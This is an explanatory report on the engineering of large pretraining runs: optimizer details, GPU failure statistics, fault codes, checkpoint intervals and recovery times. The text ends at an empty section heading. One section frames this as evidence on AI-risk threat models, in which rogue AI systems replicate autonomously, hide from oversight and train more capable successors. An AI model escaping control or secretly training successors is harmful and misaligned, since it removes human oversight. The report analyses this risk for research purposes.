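# Tacit engineering knowledge and failure modes in large-scale pretraining

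## How a large pretraining run works and where experience comes in

A large language model begins as billions of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making it useful, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This work requires many processors. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) over about two months. A single GPU would have needed more than 160 years, and the model would not have fitted into its memory.

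Engineers spread a run over hundreds or thousands of GPUs and keep them synchronized for weeks. In that time machines break, storage stalls, and the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, sometimes jumps or climbs without coming back down. People who have run several such jobs know a good deal about how to handle these problems. They have published some of this knowledge and built some of it into software. It is harder to say how much only they know, and how badly a team without them would do.

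### One training step

Pretraining repeats a single cycle, the training step. For OPT-175B, each step processed a batch of about 2 million tokens, or roughly a thousand sequences of 2,048 tokens. The team planned its schedule for 300 billion tokens, or about 150,000 steps.

At the start of a step the training program deals out the batch, so that each GPU, or each small group of GPUs, gets different sequences and runs them through the model. At every position the model produces logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text:

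$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Foreman (2026), in the Argonne National Laboratory lecture slides *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, reports a final loss of 2.03 for a model with 2 billion parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for the right token.

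Each GPU then works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The gradients differ because each GPU processed different text. The GPUs average them over the network in an operation called an all-reduce, and the optimizer (AdamW, in most runs) uses the average to update the parameters before the next step begins.

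The averaging is where the trouble starts. It cannot finish before the last contribution arrives, so a step takes roughly

$$T_{\text{step}} \approx \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_K) + t_{\text{network}}$$

where $t_k$ is the time that GPU number $k$ needs for its share. If 991 GPUs finish in ten seconds and one takes thirteen, the step takes thirteen and the other 991 sit idle for three. A machine that keeps working but holds up the rest in this way has a slow-node fault. A machine that dies sends nothing at all, and the others block inside the exchange until some timeout ends the job. Foreman puts it bluntly: the job dies when any node dies, a node being one server, usually with eight GPUs. The rate of failures therefore grows about in proportion to the number of nodes, and interruptions in the largest runs come hours apart.

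### Splitting the batch and splitting the model

In the plain form of data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. If one GPU died, the rest could, in principle, average over one fewer and carry on rather than stop. Adding GPUs speeds up training by allowing larger batches. Up to a certain batch size, doubling the batch about halves the number of steps, but beyond it, Foreman warns, the speedup levels off and training gets less stable.

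Large models don't fit plain data parallelism, in which every GPU stores the whole model. Foreman gives the usual memory budget as 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and the two running averages the optimizer keeps. At that rate, 175 billion parameters take 2.8 terabytes, or 35 times the memory of one of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Meta used. Engineers solve this with sharding, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and averages and fetches the rest from the other GPUs when it needs them. Sharding is still data parallelism, since each GPU processes its own text, but it adds network traffic.

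Tensor parallelism goes further and divides the arithmetic inside a layer. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a large matrix of parameters, so two GPUs can each take half of the matrix, multiply, and combine the results. Because they have to combine results in every layer, many times per step, engineers keep these GPUs inside one node, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different GPUs. Foreman advises adding these methods only as memory limits require them, because each is harder to run than the one before.

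When a GPU fails in a sharded job, it may have held a slice of the model that exists nowhere else in working memory. Unless the software maintains duplicates, the remaining GPUs cannot continue, and the team has to restart the whole job from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state.

### The AdamW update

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, as a repair to an older optimizer named Adam. For each parameter $\theta$, with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, it computes

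$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The running average $m$ tracks the recent direction of the gradient, and $v$ tracks its recent squared size. Both start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects for this. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how many recent steps each average covers, about $1/(1-\beta)$. Loshchilov and Hutter's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 give about 10 and 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.95, so $v$ covered only about 20 steps and adjusted much sooner when gradients changed size. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far parameters move, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that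 prevents division by zero.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ largely cancels the gradient's size. A parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate each step, whether that gradient is large or tiny. A parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign has an $m$ near zero and hardly moves.

The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter gently towards zero. With Adam, people used to add this pull to the gradient, so dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ weakened it for parameters with large gradients. AdamW avoids this by applying the pull separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as the typical value for language models, and OPT-175B used this value.

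*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out that Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the weight decay by a schedule factor but not by the base learning rate, whereas PyTorch, the standard software library, multiplies it by the full learning rate. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and OPT-175B's peak learning rate of 0.00012, the PyTorch form shrinks a parameter by 0.0012% per step. The original form, with its schedule factor at 1, shrinks it by 10% per step, which on its own takes it below 1% of its initial size within 50 steps. Using a $\lambda$ chosen for the PyTorch form in the original formula will therefore wreck the run.

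### Warmup, clipping and 16-bit numbers

On the first step, the corrected averages equal $g$ and $g^2$, so the fraction in the update is $+1$ or $-1$ for nearly every parameter, and each of these parameters moves by the full learning rate based on a single batch. Warmup keeps these early moves small by raising the learning rate gradually from zero. For OPT-175B, the learning rate rose to its peak over 2,000 steps, then declined slowly to a tenth of the peak.

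Gradient clipping deals with the occasional freak batch. The program computes the gradient norm $\lVert g \rVert$, the overall size of the gradient across all parameters, and shrinks the gradient if the norm exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues started with $c = 1$. AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$ only partly protects against outlier gradients. With their constants, if a parameter whose gradients have size 1 and random sign receives a single gradient of 100, $m$ jumps to about 10 and $\sqrt{v}$ to about 22, so the parameter immediately moves by 0.45 learning rates. Because $m$ fades slowly, the outlier keeps moving the parameter for dozens of steps, by nearly six learning rates in total, compared with about one for an ordinary gradient. Meanwhile, the larger $v$ shrinks the updates from ordinary gradients.

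A 16-bit number takes half the memory and network traffic of a 32-bit one, and GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers faster, but 16-bit formats have less precision or range. FP16 cannot represent anything smaller than about 0.00000006, so small gradients become zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor, which enlarges every gradient equally, and dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. Dynamic loss scaling lowers the factor whenever a number overflows and raises it again after a period without overflows. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has the range of 32-bit numbers but fewer digits. In either format, adding a tiny update to a much larger parameter can leave it unchanged because the sum rounds back to the old value. This is why Foreman's memory budget includes a more precise copy of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues kept OPT-175B's parameters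 in FP16 and AdamW's averages in 32-bit numbers, and used dynamic loss scaling.

### Tacit knowledge, and what a newcomer team may lack

Everything described so far has been published. A person could learn it in a week and still be a poor choice to put in charge of a thousand GPUs. The usual explanation comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in which the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell. The familiar example is riding a bicycle, whose physics Polanyi had described in an earlier book. The rider corrects a lean by steering along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not enable anyone to ride.

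Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down. Some of it, such as a habit nobody has bothered to record, could easily go into a manual, but some, such as a cyclist's balance, can't be fully put into words. Sociologists have studied how both kinds pass between laboratories, and pretraining surely involves both.

A newcomer team, whether human or AI, is one in which no member has run a large pretraining job in a laboratory. Some of what the team doesn't know is factual, such as the value of $\beta_2$, the length of the warmup, and the two conventions for weight decay. Not knowing even an obscure fact can do harm, but the team can learn these facts by reading, so an AI system that has absorbed most of the public technical literature starts with an advantage over a human beginner.

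Judgement from past runs is harder to look up than a rule. A common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. When Foreman's team applied it to a model with 80 billion parameters, the run broke down at step 7 instead of step 29. Several optimizers failed on that model in much the same way, and in the slides Foreman attributes this to 16-bit arithmetic at that model's width rather than to poor tuning. A newcomer could have looked up the rule, but suspecting the number format when the learning rate was the more obvious cause took some feel for how such failures usually look. Now that Foreman has published the case, others can look it up too. Each published record adds a little to what can be looked up, but readers still have to notice that their own case resembles the published one.

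The remaining gap is access to people. Meta's team took machines out of the cluster when diagnostics pointed to a fault, but somebody then had to repair or replace them. Foreman tells users of Argonne's computers to build on the software the facility has prepared for each machine, and thanks Intel for its support with the processors and communication software. Reading and judgement can't replace a technician in the machine room or a manufacturer's engineer who can explain an undocumented error code. A team can buy some of this help, since it normally comes with a rented cluster.

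### Why the question matters for AI risk

Some threat models in AI safety concern systems that operate with no owner and outside anyone's control. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early report from the evaluation organisation METR, defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install and improve oneself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. The definition does not include training a new model, but the report lists this among the possible consequences, since large numbers of copies might improve themselves and "possibly train more advanced successors". The scenario is worse if the systems can pretrain, because they might then overtake the models that others have trained, whereas systems that can only copy and fine-tune themselves depend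 on those models. The agents tested in 2023 were far from being able to replicate autonomously or pretrain a model. They completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the task closest to pretraining only involved adapting an existing model to longer texts.

Later publications have not settled the point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, finds that capabilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests, but judges the evidence insufficient to say how far this would carry over to real risk. It counts the automation of AI research among the capabilities that could speed up a loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties. They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available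 studies pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and the ability to train a successor is not among the eight properties.

Arguments about successors tend to focus on secrecy. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* holds that an escaped system would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources all at once. In an undated forum exchange about the post, one side says that large training runs would expose a hiding system, and the other replies that companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines train models without outsiders knowing the details. The reply is weaker than it looks, because those companies are publicly known and both were founded by OpenAI veterans, who already had experience. Whether a group without such experience could finish a run at all is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it is in what past teams have published about their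 own runs.

### The public records

The earliest of the main records is Meta's logbook of the OPT-175B run, released with Zhang and colleagues' paper. BigScience, an open research collaboration, described the training of its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in a 2022 paper. The GLM-130B paper covers the training of a bilingual model in those years. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 documents a run on about 16,000 GPUs. Foreman's August 2026 slides collect lessons from Argonne's supercomputers, including runs that failed. The fullest release is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the training logs, intermediate checkpoints, data and code for six models.

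## How often the machines fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed public count of failures in a single run. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and recorded 466 interruptions over one 54-day period. It had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Automation handled nearly all of them, and only three interruptions in the period needed significant manual work.

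| Cause of the unexpected interruption | Count | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
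| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other host parts (drives, power supplies, chassis, boards, CPUs, memory) | 14 | 3.3% |
| Software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

I calculated the shares above by dividing each count by 419, because the paper misprints the first share. It lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1%, which doesn't match their share of all 466 interruptions either. The same error makes the paper's total for GPU problems 58.7% instead of 64%. Data Center Dynamics repeated the 30.1% figure in *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

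Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, but this figure is hard to reproduce. Counting everything except software bugs, dependencies and unexplained timeouts gives 356 interruptions, or 85%. The share comes near 78% only if network faults are also excluded. In a later engineering post, Meta (2025) gives "over 66%" for a narrower list of parts. Hardware clearly causes most of the interruptions, but its exact share depends on what one counts as hardware.

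Meta's earlier run, OPT-175B, had much more trouble with far fewer machines. Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months on 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. In that time the team swapped out over 100 hosts, from a job that used 124 at a time, assuming the usual eight GPUs per host. The team estimated "70+" automatic restarts by subtracting the manual restarts from the number of hosts removed. This assumes a separate restart for each removed host, so the estimate would be too high if any restart removed more than one.

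Newer records from small clusters show less frequent failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 nodes, on which the Korean developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. Lablup, which supplied the scheduling software, lists 17 failure events in 55 days, about one every three days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware issues almost every week during the training of a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare nodes in addition to the 60 in use.

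### From one GPU to a hundred thousand

A failure every three hours at Meta and one every three days at Lablup sound like very different levels of reliability. Most of the difference is just the size of the cluster. To compare the two, one can work out how many GPU-hours of work each failure cost:

$$H = \frac{N \times t}{F}$$

The number of GPU-hours per failure is $Nt/F$, where $N$ is the number of GPUs, $t$ the length of the period in hours and $F$ the number of failures. For Llama 3 this gives $16{,}384 \times 1{,}296 / 419$, or about 51,000 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption. The same calculation gives about 14,000 for OPT-175B, which had 105 restarts in 60 days, and about 39,000 for Lablup's cluster. Lablup's figure is based on only 17 events, so chance alone could easily move it by a quarter.

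At the Llama 3 rate, a single GPU, together with its share of the server and network around it, would cause trouble once in almost six years. If GPUs fail independently, $N$ of them fail $N$ times as often, so the expected time between failures is

$$T = \frac{H}{N}$$

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, cites a failure estimate for network links alone. If each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would lose its first link in under half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

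The three records imply these intervals:

| Record | GPU-hours per failure | 1,000 GPUs | 16,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 14,000 | 14 hours | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 39,000 | 39 hours | 2.4 hours | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 51,000 | 51 hours | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |

These are averages, and random failures cluster. The chance of going a time $t$ without a failure is $e^{-t/T}$. A team with 1,000 GPUs and Llama 3's failure rate would have about a 4% chance of going a week without one. On 16,384 GPUs, the chance of getting through a given day without a failure is below one in 2,000.

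The rule also implies that, for a fixed number of GPU-hours, the expected number of failures doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. A job of 1.4 million GPU-hours would have about 28 failures at the Llama 3 rate and about 105 at the OPT rate, whether it ran on 1,000 GPUs for two months or on 10,000 for six days.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta tested the rule on real jobs in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), using 11 months of data from two clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and one with about 8,000. The time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to job size from around 32 GPUs up to about 4,000, where their data stops. They found 6.50 failures per thousand node-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller, or about 30,000 and 82,000 GPU-hours per failure. From the larger cluster's rate, they projected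 a failure every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes at 131,072. Their reported average of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs seems inconsistent with that rate, which implies 29 hours.

As expected, short jobs mostly avoid hardware failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares short and long jobs within one organisation, using clusters in Shanghai. It reports that only 6.7% of the evaluation tasks on one cluster hit any error and none hit a GPU or NVLink failure, while hardware failures were more frequent in pretraining. A newcomer whose experience comes from short jobs could therefore have worked with GPUs for a long time and hardly ever seen one break.

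The rule may be too optimistic at the largest scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. That is about 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption, clearly better than Llama 3, and by the rule it should mean one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The paper gives 18 minutes, which it calls an estimate in one place and production data in another. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs extra layers of switches to join them, which might explain part of the gap, but this is a guess.

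### What counts as a failure

GPU-hours per failure range from about 14,000 to 83,000. The GPU generation explains little of this variation, since OPT-175B and both research clusters used A100s and cover almost the whole range. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads wore out the GPUs on their larger cluster, where technicians replaced them at about three times the smaller cluster's rate.

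The comparison is also rough because the definitions differ. OPT's number is an estimate based on removed hosts. Llama 3's includes software bugs, and counting only the 78% of failures that Meta blames on hardware would raise it to about 65,000 GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues count a failure when a node dies or when a job crashes within minutes of a serious hardware alarm, which leaves out most bugs in users' own programs. Lablup's 17 events include five that match none of its hardware categories, and some of those five were only slowdowns. In a closer analysis of the same period, Lablup counts 21 single-node failures in 14 outages, which would give 32,000 GPU-hours per failure or 48,000 per outage, instead of 39,000.

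Published papers sometimes confuse these definitions. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware occurred about every four hours.

The largest count is ByteDance's, where Wan and colleagues list 55,365 incidents over three months in 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. It is also the hardest to turn into a rate, because they don't give the GPU-hours. Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's programming layer for GPUs, make up 36% of the incidents, followed by engineers stopping a job to change its code or data (17%) and jobs that hang without any message (10%). The paper's example of a job on 1,000 GPUs is easier to compare. It went through 28 runs in ten days, or roughly 9,000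 GPU-hours per run, but this includes deliberate stops by engineers. *K2-Horizon* is otherwise thorough, but it counts restarts by how far they set training back, regardless of cause, so it doesn't give a hardware failure rate.

The failure rate can vary widely even on one cluster with one definition of failure. On Meta's larger research cluster, the monthly average varied about sevenfold within a year. Some of the peaks were real, such as one caused by bad network links on a handful of nodes in the summer of 2024. Others appeared because operators had added health checks, which detected faults that had probably been there before. A low failure count from a new team may therefore mean good hardware or poor monitoring.

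### What breaks

GPU memory is near the top of most lists of failure causes. Each GPU has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and heat, cosmic rays, wear or a manufacturing defect can flip a stored bit. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a group. If two flip, the hardware can only detect the error, and the affected program has to stop because its data is wrong. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that these double-bit errors were the main infrastructure failure in its reinforcement-learning runs, a later stage of training.

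In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, memory caused 155 of 678 unexpected interruptions, or 23%, more than any other source. The share caused by faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7%, which Salpekar and colleagues attribute to earlier work on specific faults and the aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs. The share caused by devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs, drives and network cards to the rest of the server, rose from negligible to 18%, partly because a firmware bug pushed solid-state drives into read-only mode. Detailed knowledge of the failures in the Llama 3 run would therefore have been a poor guide to the failures in its successor.

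Failures in the links between GPUs are harder to diagnose. Inside a node, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, and a program on one GPU can read another's memory almost as if it were local. When the link breaks, the read often stalls without returning a clear error code, as Meta found with Llama 3. Between nodes, the weak points are network cards, optical cables and switches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes network-card failures that appeared as hangs instead of crashes, because a bug in the version of NCCL used, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, kept the errors from reaching the training program.

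Drivers and the operating system on the host also cause failures. A driver bug was the main source of job failures on Meta's larger research cluster in late 2023. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, operating-system faults usually went away after a reboot. Some failures have mundane causes. The Beam job once crashed because its login credentials expired mid-run, and most of its node failures came from power faults, which the provider fixed promptly.

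Different teams can classify the same fault differently. In ByteDance's earlier Minder study, which Lablup reproduces, memory errors account for 38.9% of failures and NVLink errors for 1.7%. Wan and colleagues, also writing about ByteDance, put GPU memory errors at 0.3%, probably because they sort incidents by the first visible symptom, and a memory fault can surface as a general CUDA error. They also traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and found that 41 came from bugs in the engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure, so an engineer can't tell from the error message alone which is at fault.

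### Reset, reboot or replace

For many GPU faults Nvidia's driver writes a number called an XID code to the system log. The code is useful because it suggests what to do next. Lablup sorts the codes it met by the remedy Nvidia recommends:

| XID code | What has happened | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program touched an invalid memory address | Restart the job |
| 43 | The GPU stopped processing | Restart the job |
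| 94 | Uncorrectable memory error, contained in one program | Restart the job |
| 119 | The GPU's control processor did not answer in time | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | NVLink error | Reset the GPU |
| 79 | The GPU "fell off the bus": the server can no longer reach it | Reboot the node |

Lablup's software follows this division. It retries the job on the same nodes after codes 31, 43 and 94, and isolates the node and moves the job to a spare after the others. The table in Lablup's paper marks code 94 as "auto-corrected", which is misleading because the code indicates errors that ECC could not correct. The hardware can confine the damage to one program and replace the defective row of memory with a spare row.

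A part doesn't need replacing the first time it produces one of these codes, but errors can accumulate until it does. A GPU that has retired eight rows in one memory bank because of uncorrectable errors raises a failure flag and needs replacing. Other warning signs are easier to miss. One GPU in Lablup's cluster retired 254 rows over 55 days, all for errors that the hardware had corrected and that Nvidia's guidance says operators can ignore. It never produced an XID code, but then the server stopped recognising it, and the operators replaced it.

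Some nodes fail repeatedly. One node, gpu071, lost a GPU to combined NVLink and bus faults on 20 October 2025 and again on 9 November, and on 29 November the control processor of one of its GPUs timed out. These were three of the ten failures that Lablup located with the help of XID codes. Repeat failures like these violate the scaling rule's assumption that failures are independent. A team that reboots such a node and puts it straight back into use may well see it crash the job again.

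The share of failures that a plain restart resolves varies widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering jobs without new machines, distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can keep running from those that first require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, restarting on the same machines resolved only 22.7%. Removing a machine flagged by monitoring resolved another 32.5%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9.2%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor.

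A human or AI operator can restart a job, reset a GPU or reboot a node remotely. Replacing a GPU or a cable takes someone in the building, and the job needs a spare node until that person arrives. XID codes cover only some faults. Network cards, optical cables and PCIe connections that slow down without failing produce no code, and 11 of the 21 node failures that Lablup examined had no XID record to identify the machine.

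## Checkpoints, restarts and the time they cost

When a node fails, the whole job sits idle until a person or program finds the faulty machine, replaces it and restarts the job from a checkpoint. Published times for this range from under 20 seconds to 53 hours, so a team can't predict how much training time it will lose from the cluster's failure rate alone.

### From the failure to the next useful step

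Recovery starts with detecting the failure. Wan and colleagues report that at ByteDance this takes about a minute for a crash that leaves an error message. A hang can take much longer, because a dead GPU looks the same as a slow one until the timeout expires. PyTorch's default timeout is about ten minutes, and Wan and colleagues mention timeouts of 30 or 60 minutes for NCCL. Their monitoring program avoids the wait by checking the machines directly. It detects an operating-system fault within 2 seconds, a missing GPU within 10 seconds and a dead network card within 30 seconds.

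The next step is to find the faulty machine and exclude it. This takes ByteDance 2 to 15 minutes when there is a clear error message, but its engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a communication hang by hand. Its software now compares what the processes on all machines are executing, finds the outliers, and removes the whole group of machines that shares a pipeline with them. In a 9,600-GPU job, such a group might have eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts losing the healthy ones because removing the whole group gets the job's thousands of other GPUs back to work sooner than pinpointing the faulty machines would.

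The scheduler then has to bring in spares. Resubmitting a whole job took ByteDance 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. To avoid resubmitting, Wan and colleagues keep standby machines that have already passed their health checks and loaded their software. They estimate from past failures how many machines might fail at once and keep enough spares for 99% of cases, which comes to four for a job on 1,024 machines. In their tests, this made rescheduling up to 11 times faster.

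Once the machines are in place, the processes have to reconnect to each other. PyTorch collects their network addresses through a single thread and sets up many overlapping communication groups, so setup time grows quickly with the size of the job. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier ByteDance measurement of about 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. When GPUs exchange data in a ring, each needs to connect to only a few fixed partners, so FFTrainer's communication software sets up only those connections.

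The job can now load its checkpoint. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter, which is Foreman's 16 bytes minus 2 for the gradient. At that rate, a checkpoint of the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open would be 1.4 terabytes, and Lablup measured about 1.3. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes across 20 sessions.

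The storage system could deliver up to 700 gigabytes per second, but the sessions read only 151 on average. Saves used 40 of a possible 250 gigabytes per second, so slow storage hardware was not the obvious cause. When 60 nodes wrote at the same moment, requests piled up. An average write request took 2.03 seconds, 93% of it in a queue. Lablup couldn't tell which component caused the queue, but it doubts that a faster network alone would shorten loading much.

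Finally, the job has to redo the steps it had completed since the checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, which mostly saved every 2.2 hours at the time, 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each. Operators who stopped a run on purpose usually did so just after a save and lost a few minutes, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours of work.

Zhao and colleagues timed recovery on 128 GPUs, up to the point where the job has loaded its state. They compared their own system, FFTrainer, with Gemini, an earlier research system for checkpointing that has nothing to do with Google's models:

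| Step | Gemini (seconds) | FFTrainer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 15 | 6 |
| Create the container | 392 | 7 |
| Install the software in it | 421 | 0 |
| Restore connections and load the state | 166 | 16 |
| Total | 994 | 29 |

A container is a packaged environment with the programs a job needs. FFTrainer prepares the container on every machine in advance, whereas the baseline downloaded and installed everything after the failure. This difference accounts for 806 of the 965 seconds saved, or 84%. The paper's 97% reduction therefore comes more from ordinary preparation, which any team could copy, than from better checkpointing.

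### How often to save

Frequent saves leave less work to redo but interrupt training more often. Suppose each save blocks training for a time $\delta$ and the job saves at intervals of $T$. The saves then take up a fraction $\delta/T$ of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it destroys $T/2$ of work on average. If failures come $M$ apart on average, this costs a further fraction $T/(2M)$, and the total loss is

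$$L(T) = \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{\delta}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2\delta M}, \qquad L(T_{\text{best}}) = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{M}}$$

John Young published this approximation in 1974. It assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate and that a save is short compared with the time between failures.

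Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3, which had an unexpected interruption every 3.09 hours. Epoch estimates from the bandwidth of Meta's storage that a save took 2.5 seconds. The best interval between saves is then about 4 minutes, and 2.1% of the time is lost. If a save took 60 seconds, the best interval would be about 19 minutes and about 10% of the time would be lost. The lost time grows only about fivefold when saves take 24 times as long because it scales with the square root of the save time.

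The time lost is also not very sensitive to the checkpoint interval. An interval twice as long as the best one raises it by a quarter, and one three times as long raises it by two thirds. For most of the run, Lablup's cluster saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times the 45 minutes the formula gives. Each save blocked training for an estimated 18 seconds, and a run failed every 56.2 hours. By Lablup's calculation, the cluster lost 2.2% of its time, and the best interval would have reduced this to 1.3%. In a later phase, on longer texts, the cluster saved every 81.5 minutes, and the time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

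So a team that had never heard of Young's formula might lose only an extra 1% of its time. Saving more often also takes up more storage. Lablup's storage use grew by 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints, and would have grown much faster if Lablup had saved three times as often without deleting old checkpoints.

### When restarting costs more than saving

The formula leaves out the time between the failure and the moment training resumes. If the job runs for $M$ on average and then stands still for $R$, this downtime takes a fraction

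$$\frac{R}{M+R}$$

of the total, however often the job saves. Lablup reports a median downtime of 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. Its 17 failure events in 55 days were about 78 hours apart (the 56.2 hours above come from a different count, of runs that ended abnormally). At 78 hours, a downtime of 3.3 hours costs about 4%, nearly twice the loss from saving and redoing work. At Llama 3's failure rate, the same downtime would cost over half of the time.

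The table below gives the loss for other combinations. Salpekar and colleagues give an interval of 18 minutes between failures for 100,000 GPUs, and Epoch estimates 3 minutes for a million.

| Downtime per failure | Failure every 78 hours | Every 3.09 hours | Every 18 minutes | Every 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 hours (Lablup, manual) | 4.1% | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 31 minutes (Lablup, loading only) | 0.7% | 14% | 63% | 91% |
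| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 2.6% | 22% | 63% |
| 29 seconds (FFTrainer) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 14% |

At five minutes per restart, Llama 3 would have lost a larger share of its training time to restarts than the 2.1% Epoch calculates for checkpoints. The table increasingly underestimates the lost time from bottom left to top right because it ignores failures during a restart, which become common once restarts take as long as the gaps between failures.

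### What automatic retries achieved

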